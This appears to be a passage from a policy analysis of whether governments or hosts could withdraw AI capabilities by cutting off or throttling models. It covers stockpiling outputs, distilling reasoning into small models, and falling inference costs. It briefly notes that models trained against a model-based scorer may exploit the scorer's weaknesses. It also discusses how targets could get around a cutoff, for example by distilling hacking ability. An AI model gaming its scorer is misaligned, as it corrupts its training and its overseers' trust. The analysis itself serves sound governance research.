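With notes prepared in advance, models needed about a fifth as many tokens to reach the same accuracy once they had the question. Using more compute to prepare the notes raised accuracy by up to 13% on one set of problems and 18% on the other. When ten questions shared the same background, the average cost per question fell by a factor of 2.5, assuming that tokens cost ten times as much when a user is waiting for the answer. With few questions per background, preparing the notes could cost more than it saved.

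The gains were smaller on realistic software work, where the notes cut token use by at most about a third. The model did better without the notes when it had plenty of compute at question time. Lin and colleagues also found that preparation helped most when another language model could easily predict the question from the background. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) likewise recommends the method when the context strongly limits what people will ask. The tests used models from 2024 and 2025, so the exact savings may differ for current systems.

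This method protects users from throttling better than from a full cutoff. If the questions are predictable, a user who needs only a fifth of the tokens can take a fivefold cut without losing accuracy. After a full cutoff, the user has to give the notes to a different model. The experiments were designed to save compute, not to prepare for a cutoff, so they don't show how much a weaker model would gain from a stronger model's notes.

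### Hoarding before a cutoff

In normal times it makes little sense to buy answers to questions that may never come up, because a customer can ask when the need arises. A likely cutoff changes this. Someone who expects one should prepare an output if

chance of cutoff × chance of needing it × chance it is still valid × value > cost

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an output costs $10 to produce and would be worth $10,000 to a customer who needed it during a cutoff. If the customer has a 5% chance of needing it and the output has an 80% chance of still being valid, preparing it is worth $400 when a cutoff is certain. When the chance of a cutoff is 1%, preparing it is worth only $4, which is less than it costs. The break-even chance is 2.5%. Cheap and potentially valuable outputs can therefore be worth storing even when a cutoff is unlikely, and many more become worth storing once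 a cutoff is announced.

A well-organised customer could do a lot in a short time. If each of the 4,000 mathematics problems took three hours of computing, solved or not, the whole set took 12,000 hours, which 500 parallel sessions would finish in a day. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* reports that nearly all the results came from one agent answering one prompt, so the work would be easy to divide. The Bun port took longer because its later stages depended on earlier ones and Sumner had to keep correcting the process.

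The June directive gave customers no notice, so they had no time to stockpile outputs. A surprise cutoff also hurts hospitals and security teams, which would have used the time to prepare a fallback. Surprise may not work as well again, because businesses now know that a model can disappear in an evening, and some will keep useful outputs in reserve. An international agreement that required consultation before a cutoff would give the governments involved time to stockpile too.

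Rate limits could slow a last-minute rush to stockpile outputs. A customer who normally uses a fifth of its quota could produce 150 days' worth of its usual output during a 30-day notice period. If the host held every customer to its recent average from the day of the announcement, a customer could stockpile outputs only by giving up current work. The host's chips also limit stockpiling, since they couldn't serve every customer at five times the usual rate. But limits on volume would hardly affect a customer who wants only a few answers, and a cap imposed at the announcement would come too late to stop one who has been collecting them for months.

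Retention rules are more useful for finding a stockpile of outputs than for removing it. If the host keeps a record of what it sent to each customer, investigators can work out what a suspect probably still has. Under Anthropic's 30-day rule for Fable 5, someone who gathered outputs and waited longer than that might escape notice. Longer retention would help investigators but put more of every customer's private material at risk. A government could also order customers to delete their outputs. Banks and hospitals might obey, because auditors can inspect their systems, but nobody can prove that no copy of a text file remains.

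A host could retain more control by keeping the outputs only on its own servers. Customers would work with them there, and the host could lock the servers in a crisis. This might suit a small programme for dangerous research, but most businesses would refuse to leave the only copy of their software with a supplier that might lock them out.

A host could also make the stockpile of vulnerabilities expire sooner. If it had records of the flaws its models found, it could report them to the software's maintainers when it announced a cutoff. It would first need permission to use its customers' confidential work this way. The maintainers would then need time to write patches, and some had already asked Anthropic in May to send its reports more slowly.

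## How much expensive reasoning can be distilled into cheap weights?

A stockpile of answers covers only the needs that somebody foresaw. A developer can preserve much more capability through distillation, which here means storing the reasoning behind the answers and training a model on it. If the training works, the model can handle similar problems that nobody prepared for, and its owner can run and copy it after a cutoff.

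In published tests, distillation transfers skill at mathematics and programming well, but most distilled models still have to reason at length to use that skill. Getting equally good answers without that reasoning is much harder.

### How distillation works

The basic process has five steps:

1. Collect problems whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics with known results or code with tests.
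2. Have a strong model, the teacher, attempt each problem many times, with long reasoning or search.
3. Keep the attempts that pass the check.
4. Train another model, the student, to reproduce them. The student can be smaller than the teacher or a copy of it.
5. Make the improved student the new teacher and start again.

Steps 2 and 3 turn compute into better training data. If the teacher solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

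1 − (1 − p)^k

A teacher model that solves a problem 10% of the time has an 88% chance of solving it at least once in 20 attempts. A student model trained only on the successes may learn to solve in one attempt what took the teacher many.

The check can cover more than the final answer. *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes how Alibaba built one such training set for its Qwen3 models. The developers removed questions that an earlier model could answer without reasoning, then generated several solutions to each remaining question. They threw out those with wrong answers, heavy repetition or clear signs of guessing.

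Step 4 works much like pretraining. For a problem x and a kept solution made of the tokens y₁ to yₙ, the student's loss is

loss = −[log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)]

Each term depends on the probability the student gives the teacher's next token, given the problem and the tokens so far. A token the student gave a 50% probability adds 0.69 to the loss, and one it gave 90% adds 0.11. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the total loss over all the kept solutions.

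The online magazine Ahead of AI points out that training on a teacher's text is not distillation in the traditional sense, where the student learns from the probabilities the teacher gives to every possible next token. Those probabilities contain more information than the one token the teacher wrote. The Qwen3 developers used both methods for their smaller models. They first trained each student on text from larger models, then had it write its own answers and trained it to bring its probabilities for each token closer to the teacher's. *Qwen3 Technical Report* says this gave better results than putting a small model through the full training process used for the largest ones, and took a tenth of the GPU time. Someone who copies a model through an API usually gets only the text, without the full set of probabilities.

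### Learning to reason or learning the answer

The solution in the loss formula can include the teacher's reasoning trace or only the answer, and these two kinds of training produce very different student models.

A student model trained on a teacher's full reasoning traces learns to reason at length. It may need less hardware than its teacher, but it still writes thousands of tokens on a hard problem. A student trained only on the teacher's answers has to reach the same conclusion in a few tokens. If it succeeds, its weights have replaced the long reasoning at serving time, so throttling compute would remove little of the capability.

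Only the student that answers quickly breaks the recall claim's first premise, that the capability depends on continued compute. A small student that reasons at length still needs compute, but its owner may need only a desktop computer to run it. This weakens the second premise, that whoever wants to withdraw the capability controls that compute.

How much hardware a smaller student saves depends on how many of its weights it uses for each token. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion of them for each token. A student that uses all of its 32 billion weights does about 86% as much arithmetic per token as R1, but it needs much less memory. At two bytes per weight, the student takes up 64 gigabytes and fits on one H200 accelerator, while R1 needs at least five even at one byte per weight.

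A student model with eight billion weights saves a lot of both. If it wrote 20,000 tokens on a hard problem at 100 tokens a second, the owner would wait a little over three minutes for the answer.

### AlphaGo Zero with and without search

The best-known success of repeated distillation is AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a search that calls the network thousands of times makes it a much stronger player. DeepMind trained the network to predict the moves that the search chose and the results of the games, so that its immediate output became more like the result of a long search. The improved network then made the search stronger, and the cycle was repeated.

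According to Ord, each round used 25,000 games, and the program played 29 million games over 40 days. That comes to roughly 1,160 rounds. The program started with a network that knew nothing about Go. After 36 hours, it was stronger than AlphaGo Lee, the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. Within 72 hours, it beat AlphaGo Lee 100 games to none.

The final system had an Elo rating of 5,185 with search and 3,055 without it. AlphaGo Lee was rated 3,739, and the best human players were in the low 3,000s. In the Elo system, the gap between two ratings predicts the result of a match:

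weaker player's expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(gap/400))

| Match | Gap | Weaker player's expected score |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero with search against its network alone | 2,130 | About 1 game in 210,000 |
| AlphaGo Zero with search against AlphaGo Lee | 1,446 | About 1 game in 4,100 |
| AlphaGo Lee against AlphaGo Zero's network alone | 684 | About 1 game in 52 |

The more extreme odds are extrapolations, since testing them would take far too many games (210,000). Still, the network without search would almost never beat the full system, although both use the same weights. Even after more than a thousand rounds of distillation, most of the system's advantage over the best humans came from computing during the game. This supports the recall claim, because an operator could remove that advantage by turning off the search.

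The same figures also support the opposite view. The network began by playing at random, and distillation made it about as strong as a top professional without any search. An operator who turned off the search would still leave that ability in the weights. Turning off the search would remove the danger if only superhuman play were dangerous, but not if professional play were enough to cause harm.

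In simpler games, training can come closer to replacing search entirely. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained about 200 networks to play Hex, in which two players compete to connect opposite sides of a board, and tested them with searches of 1 to 512 positions per move. Each tenfold increase in training compute let a player use about 15 times less compute during the game and remain equally strong, until the search had shrunk to a single position.

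At that rate, a player could give up a 64-fold search in exchange for about 34 times more training:

10^(log 64 / log 15) ≈ 34

Equivalently, ten times more compute during play had about the same effect as seven times more training compute. This is within the three-to-tenfold range that Epoch AI later estimated for other systems.

The trade surprised Jones, who had expected the same improvement to take far less compute during play than in training. A search only has to find a good move in the current position, while training has to prepare the network for every position that might come up. This suggests that distillation is most useful when many future problems resemble one another.

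Hex on a nine-by-nine board is also an unusually easy case. Jones could train a network to play almost perfectly in about three hours on one graphics card, so the weights could reach the ceiling on performance. Go is far larger, and the AlphaGo Zero network alone ended up far weaker than the system with search. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) reports that other researchers found the same steady gains from training compute in Connect Four and Pentago, but those gains don't guarantee that training can replace search completely.

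### Small models that reason at length

The best evidence that a small student model can learn to reason comes from language models. DeepSeek first trained R1-Zero, the forerunner of R1, by reinforcement learning alone, without example solutions. DeepSeek later used R1's outputs to train smaller Qwen and Llama models.

The table compares R1 with two of these students on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), which has 30 questions a year, and on GPQA Diamond's science questions. The 32-billion-weight student's scores are averages over repeated runs in *Evaluation is All You Need* (2025). The other scores come from *Qwen3 Technical Report*.

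| Model | Weights | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 671 billion | 79.8% | 70.0% | 71.5% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 70 billion | 70.0% | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 32 billion | 71.6% | 57.2% | 67.5% |

The smaller student has less than a twentieth of R1's weights but scored only eight points lower on the 2024 exam and four points lower on the science questions. Averages matter because single runs are unreliable. In *Evaluation is All You Need*, the same student's scores on the 2024 exam ranged from 60% to 80%. A five-point lead on one run of this exam is therefore weak evidence that one model is better than another.

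*Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) reports that small models trained on R1's outputs outperformed models of the same size that DeepSeek trained with the same reinforcement learning it had used on R1. A likely reason is that reinforcement learning can only reward strategies a model tries, and a small model may rarely try the best ones, which R1 has already found.

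Passing reasoning skills from one model to another may take surprisingly little data. *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) trained Qwen2.5-32B on only 920 examples, which were every AIME problem from 1983 to 2023 with solutions written by R1. The distilled model could outperform versions of the same base model trained directly by reinforcement learning, which usually needs far more data and compute. Since 920 examples are too few to teach much mathematics, the base model probably already had most of the knowledge from pretraining and learned from R1 how to use it. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) likewise argues that pretrained models have substantial potential for complex reasoning. If so, a cap on pretraining would also limit distillation by limiting the models available as students.

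Larger datasets improve the results further. *Not All Correct Answers Are Equal* (2025) describes 1.89 million checked solutions from three teachers, including R1. The best students did about as well as R1 itself, scoring 84.3% on the 2024 exam, 72.2% on the 2025 exam and 65.9% on LiveCodeBench, a programming test. The choice of teacher mattered even though the solutions had all been checked. The most useful solutions varied more in length, which may have taught the students to write briefly on easy problems and at length on hard ones.

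Qwen3 shows that a small student model can be capable. The version with eight billion weights scored 76.0% on the 2024 exam when it reasoned, ten points below the Qwen3 model with 235 billion. The developers allowed up to 38,912 output tokens per question.

### Answers without the long reasoning

The same small model's score on the 2024 exam falls from 76.0% to 29.1% when its reasoning is switched off. So the distilled ability takes less compute to run, but it still depends on serving-time compute.

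The largest Qwen3 model has the same weakness, but only on some tasks. *Qwen3 Technical Report* gives its scores with and without reasoning, from the same weights:

| Test | With reasoning | Without reasoning | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 81.5 | 24.7 | 56.8 |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | 80.3 | 37.7 | 42.6 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 70.7 | 35.3 | 35.4 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 71.1 | 62.9 | 8.2 |
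| Creative Writing | 84.6 | 80.4 | 4.2 |
| MMLU-Redux (general knowledge) | 92.7 | 89.2 | 3.5 |

"Without reasoning" means the model skips the separate reasoning trace, but it can still write out steps in its reply. The scores in the third column are therefore an upper limit on what it could do in a few tokens.

The scores without reasoning are still high by older standards. On the 2024 exam, the largest Qwen3 model scored 40.1%, compared with 18.9% for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and 11.1% for a version of GPT-4o from November 2024. The eight-billion-weight student also beat both older models. Some of this improvement may come from distilled reasoning, but Qwen3 also had better pretraining, and the scores don't show how much each contributed.

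Researchers have tried for several years to train models to skip written reasoning steps. In *Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation*, Deng, Prasad and colleagues (2023) moved the reasoning from written words into the model's hidden layers, the stages of calculation inside the network. Their models solved multi-digit multiplication and school mathematics problems that had previously required written steps, and did so about as fast as a model that answered without any reasoning steps.

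In 2024, researchers tried a simpler approach on Llama-2-70B-chat, an open-weight model. They let it take extra steps on each question, kept the answers that repeated attempts agreed on, and trained the same model to give those answers directly. On one task, joining the last letters of several words, the original model's accuracy was 30% when it answered directly and 44.5% with the extra steps. After distillation, it reached 98% without the extra steps, or 87.5% when the training answers weren't filtered. The distilled model could outperform the original because it had practised one narrow task with filtered answers.

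A puzzle about coin flips is a better measure of how much reasoning carried over. The model scored 56.1% when it answered directly, 77.2% with the extra steps and 75.7% after distillation:

(75.7 − 56.1) / (77.2 − 56.1) ≈ 93%

Distillation kept about 93% of the gain from the extra steps. It also worked when the model judged which of two replies was better. The original procedure used five to six times as much compute as an ordinary verdict, and the distilled model did better with only four tokens of output.

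The same method failed on school mathematics, partly because only about 57% of the answers used for training were correct. The tasks also differ, because the model repeats one simple rule in the coin puzzle, while each mathematics problem can call for a different sequence of steps. The successes of Deng and colleagues show that weights can absorb some calculations of this kind, but not that they can absorb the thousands of tokens that current models write on competition problems.

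Some of those tokens are unnecessary. *Learning from Partial Chain-of-Thought via Truncated-Reasoning Self-Distillation* (2026) points out that student models can copy long, useless stretches of reasoning from their teachers along with the useful parts. A developer can train a model to leave these out with little or no loss of accuracy. Its answers then take fewer tokens, even though no difficult step has moved into the weights. *Qwen3 Technical Report* describes a related ability that appeared without specific training. When the developers stopped a model partway through its reasoning and told it to answer, it could use what it had worked out so far.

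*Better Starts, Better Ends* (2026) repeatedly distils a model's own reasoning to compress it, while *Masked Self-Distillation* (2026) aims to internalise the reasoning. *Reason Wide, Not Deep* (2026) instead extracts the procedures that a model repeatedly works out in a field such as retail and turns them into reusable skills, so the model doesn't have to rediscover them. But one Qwen model did worse at retail tasks with the skills than without them, which the paper takes as a sign that the process is not always reliable.

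### What students fail to learn

A small model can store less knowledge than a large one. On SuperGPQA, a test covering many academic subjects, larger pretrained Qwen3 models score higher: 20.9% with 1.7 billion weights, 31.6% with eight billion, 39.8% with 32 billion and 44.1% with 235 billion. These scores are from before distillation, but longer reasoning is unlikely to close the gap, because a model can't work out most facts it never learned. A student that reasons well about mathematics may therefore be a poor substitute for a frontier model on a task that also requires detailed knowledge of chemistry or biology.

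Size also limits what a model can do without reasoning. Each token passes through a fixed number of layers, so a long chain of dependent steps may not fit into one pass. Writing out intermediate steps lets the model use the result of one pass in the next. Distillation can make each pass more useful, but it doesn't add layers.

Distilled skill can also be narrow. The Qwen3 developers tested several models on the 2024 AIME problems translated into 55 languages. R1's score fell from 79.8% to 73.5%, while its 70-billion-weight student's fell from 70.0% to 29.3%. The problems were the same, so the student had evidently not learned to apply its skill as broadly as its teacher, though the Llama model it started from may also have been weak in many of those languages. The student was also further behind R1 on the creative writing test than on the original AIME problems, scoring 62.1 to R1's 85.5.

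The 2025 exam gives a weaker sign of the same problem. DeepSeek released the student models before that exam, so its questions can't have been in their training data. R1 scored about ten points lower than on the 2024 exam, and the two students about 14 points lower. With only 30 questions a year, this difference could be due to chance.

### When there is no reliable check

Distillation works best when a computer can tell good answers from bad ones. Suppose the check accepts every correct answer but also lets through a share e of the wrong ones. The correct share of the training data is then

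p / (p + e(1 − p))

If the check accepts every correct answer but also 5% of wrong ones, a teacher that succeeds 10% of the time produces training data that is 69% correct. For a teacher that succeeds 1% of the time, the figure is 17%. A small flaw in the check therefore matters most on the hardest problems, where a developer would most want to distil expensive reasoning.

*DeepSeek-R1* reports that dependable automatic scoring is hard to build for tasks such as writing. If another model does the scoring, the model in training may learn to exploit the scorer's weaknesses instead of improving. For such tasks, DeepSeek relied on human annotators and ran only a few hundred steps of reinforcement learning. Ord thinks developers could still use extra compute to produce better training data in less clear-cut fields, for example by generating many essays, editing them intensively and keeping the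 best.

These limits affect what a cutoff can withdraw, because serving-time compute helps most on tasks with answers that are easy to check, and those tasks are also the easiest to distil. Hacking is a worrying example, because an attempt to exploit a software flaw either works or fails. Throttling a hosted model could take away much of the hacking ability it gives an attacker, but a developer with enough successful attempts could already have trained much of that ability into another model.

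Long projects are harder to distil. Each attempt takes more compute, so the same budget produces fewer examples, and the result may take hours to test. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that DeepSeek did little reinforcement learning on software engineering tasks for this reason, and that R1 improved little on its predecessor at those tasks. Newer models are far better at long programming tasks than R1 was in January 2025. Even so, operations that need tens of millions of tokens, such as taking over a whole corporate network, will probably be among the last that a small distilled model can perform.

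### Has anyone repeated the process with language models?

AlphaGo Zero improved so much because DeepMind repeated the process more than a thousand times. In October 2025, Ord wrote that no one had seen laboratories do this successfully with language models, and he treated this as a reason for caution. He suggested that the gains might level off quickly, that each round might need a larger model or take too long, or that the engineering might take years. He also thought it might work only in mathematics and programming.

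DeepSeek had already used parts of this process to make R1, alternating between training on examples and reinforcement learning. R1-Zero, trained without examples, scored 77.9% on the 2024 AIME. DeepSeek then trained a new version on a small set of reasoning examples, which scored only 59.0%. Further rounds raised the score to 74.0%, 78.1% and finally 79.8%. The final model scored only about two points higher than R1-Zero in mathematics, but its score on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, rose from 50.0% to 65.9%. DeepSeek was mainly trying to make the model more useful and readable, so this was not a fair test of how far repetition could go.

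Extra compute also helped after training. According to *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI*, R1-Zero's score rose from 71.0% to 86.7% when DeepSeek took the most common answer from many attempts. (The 71.0% comes from an earlier version of DeepSeek's paper.) A cutoff could remove this advantage, as it could the advantage from AlphaGo Zero's search, but the developer can also use the better answers in the next round of distillation.

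Ord mentions reports that OpenAI used many runs of o1 to generate training data for o3. If the reports are right, a leading laboratory completed at least one round of the process. But o3 also reasons at length, and it could use far more serving-time compute than the earlier models. The reports don't describe a model that matched o1's answers without its reasoning.

More recently, McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models succeed with smaller token budgets. This would happen if developers were moving reasoning into the weights, but better pretraining or tools could have the same effect. GPT-6 Astra's high score on ARC-AGI-3 with no extra reasoning is even harder to interpret, because that setting cost more to run.

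A company that made the full process work might not announce it. Ord points out that a company could use serving-time compute to improve its best models internally without anyone outside knowing. Oversight under the EU AI Act begins only when the company places the model on the European market. A government that planned to rely on throttling would therefore need to know, even before release, what the company's newest model can do with little or no reasoning.

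## How quickly does the same capability become cheap to run?

Even if nobody distils a capability, it still gets cheaper to run because models, chips and the software that runs them keep improving. A cutoff works only while the capability needs more compute than the party being cut off can get elsewhere, and that period shortens as costs fall.

### How long a cutoff could work

Suppose a task costs C today, the target of a cutoff can still spend B on it, and the cost falls by a factor of r each year. After t years the task costs C / rᵗ. The target can afford it again once that figure has fallen to B, which takes

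T = log(C/B) / log(r) years

If the task costs 100 times what the target can spend, T is about 2.9 years at r = 5, two years at r = 10 and 1.2 years at r = 50. If it costs 1,000 times what the target can spend, T at r = 10 rises by only one year, to three.

Gaps of this size occur in practice. When ARC Prize tested o3-preview on the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles in December 2024, the low-compute mode cost $27 per puzzle. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) puts the high-compute mode at about $3,000 per puzzle, roughly 110 times as much. At r = 10, someone who could afford only the low-compute mode would have had to wait until about the end of 2026 to get the high-compute mode's results.

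Costs start falling when the capability first appears, so a delay in ordering a cutoff shortens the time it can be effective. With a hundredfold gap and r = 10, a government that acts 18 months after a model's launch has about six months before falling costs close the gap. Falling costs hardly affect a short cutoff. At this rate, they would have dropped by about 11% over the 19 days that Fable 5 was unavailable.

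B can stand for money or chips. A business that loses one supplier can spend its budget with another, and it benefits from anything that lowers market prices. A state under export controls may have plenty of money but a fixed stock of chips, so it benefits only if the task takes less computing. The two targets therefore need different values of r.

### Rival estimates of the decline

Published estimates of r range from less than 2 to 900, mainly because they measure different things.

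The highest figures come from prices per token. Epoch AI measured how quickly the price of matching a given model's score fell on six benchmarks over three years. For GPT-4's level on doctoral-level science questions, the price fell by a factor of 40 a year. For other milestones, the yearly factor ranged from 9 to 900, but the fastest falls were recent and might not persist. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price* reports a similar calculation from Stanford's AI Index, in which the price of GPT-3.5-level performance fell from $20 to $0.07 per million tokens between November 2022 and October 2024. That is about 19-fold a year.

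Token prices are a poor guide to what reasoning models cost to use. A model with half the price per token that writes ten times as many tokens costs five times as much to use. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) acknowledges in a footnote that the earlier token-price analysis "isn't ideal evidence", both for this reason and because developers may have trained models on the benchmarks.

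Gundlach and colleagues, who work at MIT FutureTech, avoided the problem by multiplying the tokens each model used on a benchmark by their price at the time. They then fitted

log(cost) = β₀ + β₁ × performance + β₂ × time

where β₂ shows how cost changes over time at constant performance, so r = e^(−β₂). For models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and cost, they found a fall of five to ten times a year between April 2024 and November 2025. The fall was slower by almost a factor of two across all models, many of which had other aims, such as speed.

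Gundlach and colleagues also tried to separate the causes. They looked at open-weight models, which face strong price competition because anyone can host them, and removed the effect of cheaper hardware. The remaining improvement was about threefold a year, which they attribute to better algorithms, a broad category that includes distillation and better training data. This figure is the most relevant one for a state with a fixed stock of chips. At r = 3, such a state would need 4.2 years to close a hundredfold gap, compared with two to three years for a customer who can buy from anyone.

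In September 2026, Epoch AI published a newer estimate that the cost of the same capability falls thirteenfold each year. *The Plunging Price of Thought*, by Luke Emberson and David Roodman, estimates what a task would cost on the cheapest suitable model at each point in time, counting all the tokens the model uses. Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias* reports that costs fell by an average of 47% per quarter across five benchmarks. Costs fell by 39–43% per quarter on games (roughly 7- to 10-fold a year) and by 50–52% in mathematics (roughly 16- to 19-fold a year).

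The fall in cost can be extreme. Early in 2025, o3 reached a given score on GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions, at an average cost of $0.30 per question. Less than 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for $0.0004 per question, a 725-fold reduction. According to Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing*, costs fell fairly steadily on a set of mock AIME problems, but on FrontierMath they barely moved for a year and then dropped sharply in mid-2026.

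Emberson and Roodman also found that costs fall fastest just after a model first reaches a level of performance. Costs fell by an average of 66% per quarter at that point (75-fold a year) and 32% per quarter two years later (about fivefold a year). If the rate slowed steadily between those points, a new capability would become 100 times cheaper in about 1.4 years. At the later rate, the next hundredfold fall would take three years. Gundlach and colleagues saw the same pattern on GPQA Diamond, where costs fell 31-fold a year for the highest band of scores and only 1.7-fold for the lowest.

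Prices may fall partly because the first company to offer a capability can charge extra until competitors arrive, an explanation that Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless* attributes to the study. That part of the fall would help customers but not anyone running a model on their own chips.

### A much slower estimate

Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, reaches a far lower figure. He builds a price index like those statistical agencies use for computers, combining 21,024 posted prices with a capability scale fitted to 4,605 benchmark scores. At constant capability, the price per token fell by about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026 (95% interval 10% to 59%), so r is about 1.7.

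Much of the difference comes from what the index covers. Zhu averages over all models on sale, whereas someone trying to get around a cutoff wants the cheapest model that is good enough. He also checked the cheapest listings above two levels of capability, but even there prices per token fell only 37% and 57% a year. Those figures still leave out changes in how many tokens a model needs.

Zhu can't tell whether the price of a completed task rose or fell. He calculated the trend in three ways, two of which showed an increase and one a decrease, and the interval for each included no change. In November he withdrew the per-task result reported in his first version because the data did not establish it. The main weakness is the token counts, which Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, measured only once, in the summer of 2026. Zhu had to assume that each model had always used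 the same number of tokens. His data also cover just 14 of the 87 models that set the lowest costs in the Epoch study, so he says they can't test its result. His finding is a reason to treat the thirteenfold figure as uncertain, but it is not evidence that task costs have stopped falling.

| Estimate | What it measures | r | Years for a hundredfold fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, tokens | Price per token at a fixed score | 9 to 900 | 2.1 to 0.7 |
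| Epoch AI, tasks | Cheapest cost per task at a fixed score | 13 | 1.8 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Cost of a whole benchmark at a fixed score | 5 to 10 | 2.9 to 2 |
| The same, algorithms only | As above, without cheaper chips or competition | 3 | 4.2 |
| Zhu, tokens | List prices across all benchmarked models | 1.7 | 9 |
| Zhu, tasks | List price times tokens used | Unclear | Unclear |

For a customer who can choose among suppliers, the cost of a task at a fixed score is the closest match to C, which suggests an r of about 5 to 13. The formula assumes a smooth decline, but prices fall in steps. Half of the total change in Zhu's index came in February and September 2025, when cheap new models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano entered his data. The index did not fall from January to July 2026.

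On 30 July, OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80%. Willison (2026) notes that OpenAI gave some of the credit to another of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol, which had found wasted work in the software that serves the models. At r = 10, a fivefold price cut immediately shortens a cutoff's useful life by more than eight months, or about a third of the time if a government had counted on two years.

### The dispute between Ord and Epoch AI

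Ord expects high running costs to last. He argues that reinforcement learning improves models mainly by teaching them to use longer reasoning well, so users pay for the improvement again on every task. His evidence includes the charts OpenAI published with o1. On a mathematics exam, 100 times more serving-time compute raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times more reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, matching the first gain through training would take 10,000 times more reinforcement learning.

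If Ord is right, the best capabilities will keep depending on compute that somebody can shut off. In its February 2026 reply, Epoch AI agrees that harder tasks often need more steps and that reinforcement learning doesn't seem to fit many more steps into each pass through the network, but it disagrees that the cost will persist. In April 2025, o4-mini needed 43 million output tokens to score about 27% on FrontierMath. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about five million for the same score. Its tokens were more expensive, but the total cost still fell roughly threefold in eight months, or about fivefold a year.

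Epoch AI also finds the evidence on reinforcement learning thin. OpenAI's charts have few points and no numbers on the compute axis, and better training methods can change the slope. In one published comparison, a newer method gained more than twice as much from each increase in compute as an older one.

The two sides are partly describing different models. Ord's related analysis of running costs used models that were the best available at release, so it could not show how cheap their abilities later became. Gundlach and colleagues found both trends in the same data. The cost of reaching a fixed score fell five- to tenfold a year, while the cost of running the newest models rose three- to 18-fold.

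There is also disagreement about what the rising bills mean. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, attributes them to models completing longer tasks, which its *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* distinguishes from spending more on the same task. Redwood estimates that the best models cost about 3% as much as a person on tasks at the limit of their ability, where they succeed half the time, and that this share hasn't grown.

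If progress came mostly from spending more on each task, throttling that spending would undo most of it. The evidence is mixed. Gundlach and colleagues found that scores on GPQA Diamond improved only about half as fast when they held cost constant, but that rising costs explained much less of the progress in mathematics and software engineering.

The 3% figure also suggests that price alone won't keep many people from a capability. Anyone who could hire a person for the job could afford the model at 33 times its current price, so a cutoff has to deny them a supplier or the chips.

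### What the benchmarks may hide

All of these estimates compare models' capabilities by their test scores. If a developer trains a small model on questions like those in the test, the model can match a larger one's score without matching its ability elsewhere. The measured cost of the capability then falls faster than the real cost.

Zhu was able to test nine of the benchmarks that link older and newer models on his scale. Six behaved differently for models released in different years, which is consistent with training on the questions. Removing those six hardly changed the ranking of models, but under one of his methods it cut the estimated yearly price decline by more than half. Two measures can therefore rank models the same way but give different estimates of how fast capability is getting cheaper. Tom's Hardware reports that in Epoch AI's study, costs fell more slowly on tests with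 randomised elements, which are harder to train for.

Small models may also be less reliable than their benchmark scores suggest. In its reply to Ord, Epoch AI says that heavily distilled models seem more brittle and do unusually well on benchmarks. It also says there is probably a size below which no amount of distillation produces a good general agent. If so, the cost of running such an agent would stop falling once models reached that size, until chips improved.

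Even the best models do worse on ordinary work than on tests. In a November 2026 trial summarised in Epoch AI's *Publications*, Epoch AI gave six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, real tasks from its own staff, and none met the standard it sets for employees. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks because a computer has to mark them, and cites internal OpenAI and Google data showing much weaker results on messy research work.

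A cutoff might therefore stay effective for longer against a user who needs broad, dependable help, such as a state running a long research programme. It is less clear that a cutoff would delay hackers, because their tasks are easy to check, and small models improve fastest on tasks of that kind.

### When can the target run the model itself?

A lower price doesn't help if the cheap model is withdrawn too. GPT-5.6 Luna made o3's science score hundreds of times cheaper to reach, but OpenAI hosts Luna and could withdraw it along with its other models. A user can escape a general cutoff only once somebody has published the weights of a good enough model (or the user has stolen them) and the user can afford enough compute to run it.

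Open-weight models tend to catch up with the best closed ones quickly. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a May 2026 finding that they trail by four months. In July, AISI estimated a lag of four to seven months on cyber tasks. In November 2025, Gundlach and colleagues found that open-weight models offered much of the best value on GPQA Diamond at low and middling prices, while closed models had the lowest error rates.

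For users at home, the model also has to fit on a single graphics card. In its review of 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models that fit on one trailed the frontier by a year or less. That estimate is about a year old, and it relies on benchmarks, so it may overstate how capable small models are.

How long a cutoff lasts therefore depends on who it targets. A state or company with its own data centre may wait only four to seven months after a capability appears, because it can run an open-weight model at full budget. A group with a hundredth of the necessary compute might wait about two years. These lags also depend on a few developers continuing to publish their best weights. If they stopped, lower running costs would help only people who already had a copy of the weights.

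### Why the newest capability can stay withdrawable

New capabilities keep arriving while old ones get cheaper. Suppose a new capability appears every year at $3,000 per task, the cost of each capability falls tenfold a year, and after a cutoff the target can spend $30 per task on a model it controls.

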